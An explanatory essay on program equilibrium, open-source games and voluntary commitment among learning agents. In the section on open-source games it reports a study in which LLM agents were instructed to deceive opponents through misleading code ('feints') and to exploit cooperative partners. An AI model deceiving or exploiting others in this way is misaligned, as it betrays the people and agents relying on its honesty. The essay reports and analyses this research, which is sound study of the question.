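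Writing a strategy as code has one clear advantage: a working program has to return some move in every situation, even one its author never considered. In *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024), GPT-4 wrote strategies in words and then simulated five-round ultimatum games, and incomplete strategies accounted for about half of the errors.

### Programs that can read each other

So far the partner has seen only the program's moves. Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 theory of program equilibrium lets each program read the other's code before either acts. Here is a short example for a prisoner's dilemma that the players meet only once:

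```
if partner_code == my_code:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both players submit this program, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player earns 3. If you submit any other program instead, the texts no longer match and your partner's program defects. You then earn at most 1, which you get by defecting too. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is an equilibrium.

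In the ordinary one-shot game, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. The program removes this temptation because it reacts to the partner's plan before the partner's move takes effect, whereas the contingent plans in trust experiments react only to moves.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a general result of this kind, called a folk theorem. Programs that read each other can sustain any feasible set of payoffs that gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. With the payoffs above, a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, qualifies.

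The theorem shows that cooperation can be stable but doesn't show that players will reach it. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. If your partner's program defects whatever it reads, the best you can do is defect and earn 1.

The copying test is also fragile. An extra space or a different variable name makes two equally cooperative programs defect against each other. Later designs have the program search for a proof that its partner will cooperate, so the texts don't have to match. But reading arbitrary code is hard. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), it was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament of such programs that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead.

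Cooperation also requires that players can't swap programs after the inspection, because a program doesn't bind its author if the author can still replace it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists swapping among the practical problems, along with code that a partner can only partly inspect.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* has players publish their strategies in ordinary language instead of formal code, and a language model interprets them. It reports that the same reasoning leads to defection when the opponent's policy is unreadable and to conditional cooperation when it is readable. The theory predicts this difference, but the evidence on unreadable opponents comes from separate experiments, so differences between the games could also have contributed.

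### Open-source games and agents told to deceive

Readable plans help only if the partner understands them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner who always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and hid the strategies' names, and 84 percent of the time when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones.

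That is good evidence that models can follow strategic code, but the test leaves out the most important part of reciprocity, the response to defection. Tit-for-tat and a program that cooperates unconditionally both cooperate for ten rounds with a constant cooperator. A player needs to tell them apart because only tit-for-tat will punish a defection.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the Kimi K2 model write programs to play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. The programs played ten rounds, then each agent read its opponent's program and wrote a new one. This cycle ran ten times. The programs could also read each other's current code while they played. Some agents were told to maximise their payoffs, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped, including through the appearance or logic of their code.

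The deceptive agents didn't earn substantially more than their opponents. All three types did best with cooperative partners, and both the deceptive and the purely payoff-maximising agents exploited them moderately. Cooperative agents mostly defended themselves by countering features of the opponent's earlier program, and sometimes copied its logic.

GPT-4o judged which programs contained a "feint", meaning code that seemed designed to mislead. Only the deceptive agents used feints with any frequency. But the judge also saw each agent's own description of its strategy, which the opponent didn't see, so its labels are better evidence of what the agents intended than of whether anyone was fooled.

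The researchers also calculated which types would spread if the more successful ones grew more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. When they repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to their partner, the payoff maximisers displaced both other types. Readable code therefore didn't reliably lead to cooperation.

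It is also unclear how much reading the opponent's code contributed to cooperation. Programs made the most use of that code in the first of the ten matches and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which need only the record of past moves. Repetition alone could therefore have supported much of the cooperation.

A one-shot game would test the theory more directly. One group would submit programs that nobody can read, another readable programs that run as submitted, and a third readable programs that it could replace afterwards. Casari and Cason compared similar conditions with human players in a partnership game.

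### Trained policies are already plans

A policy learned by reinforcement already specifies a response to every move the agent can observe. If such an agent is the trustee in an investment game and observes "the trustor sent $5", its policy gives the same response whether a trustor really sent the money or a researcher entered the number to fill in a table. Planning and responding directly therefore can't produce different results when the policy is fixed and the observation is identical.

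A difference can appear if the researcher changes what the agent observes, for example by adding a marker that shows whether the transfer is real. It can also appear if training continues between the two measurements. The table then describes an earlier policy, and the plan is binding only if a rule freezes the policy or runs the old table. *Conditional Recall* mentions work on agents that instead commit to a learning algorithm, which fixes how their behaviour will change.

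Training also affects how informative each entry in such a table is. A trustee that learns only from its own reward in one-shot games will tend to return less and less, because every dollar it returns lowers its reward. A trustor that learns from the results will then stop sending money. Once transfers are rare, the trustee gets little further training on how to respond to them. The researcher can still read off a return for a $10 transfer, but it may be left over from early training, or close to random if the trustee hardly ever received $10.

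Agents that can see each other's policies don't always learn to cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 study by Adrian Hutter in which such reinforcement-learning agents did not converge on cooperation. The copying program suggests one possible reason. If both agents always defect, an agent that switches to the copying program alone still earns 1, because its code doesn't match its partner's. Both would earn 3 if they switched together, but neither gets any extra reward for switching first.

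### Commitments that take effect only if everyone agrees

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) gives learning agents a way to take that step together. Each round has three stages:

1. Every agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Every agent sees the proposals and decides whether to commit.
3. If all of them commit, they carry out the proposed actions. If anyone declines, they all choose freely.

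In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma above, suppose both agents propose to cooperate. If both commit, each earns 3. If either declines, both choose freely, and two selfish agents would defect and earn 1 each. Committing is safe because it never requires an agent to cooperate while its partner is free to defect. An agent that committed to cooperate regardless of whether its partner also committed could earn 0.

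The agents learn both what to propose and when to commit, and each still seeks only its own long-term reward. The training method accounts for how one agent's decision to commit depends on what the others do. In several kinds of social dilemma, these agents significantly outperformed agents that learned independently, and they also outperformed agents that could pay each other through contracts and agents that could hand their decisions to a mediator. They often reached commitments that benefited everyone.

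This is the most direct evidence here that self-interested learning agents can use commitments to cooperate. The proposals are visible and become binding once everyone commits, so this evidence doesn't show that making a plan is enough for cooperation. The proposals are also simpler than a trustee's contingent plan, because each names only one action for the current round.
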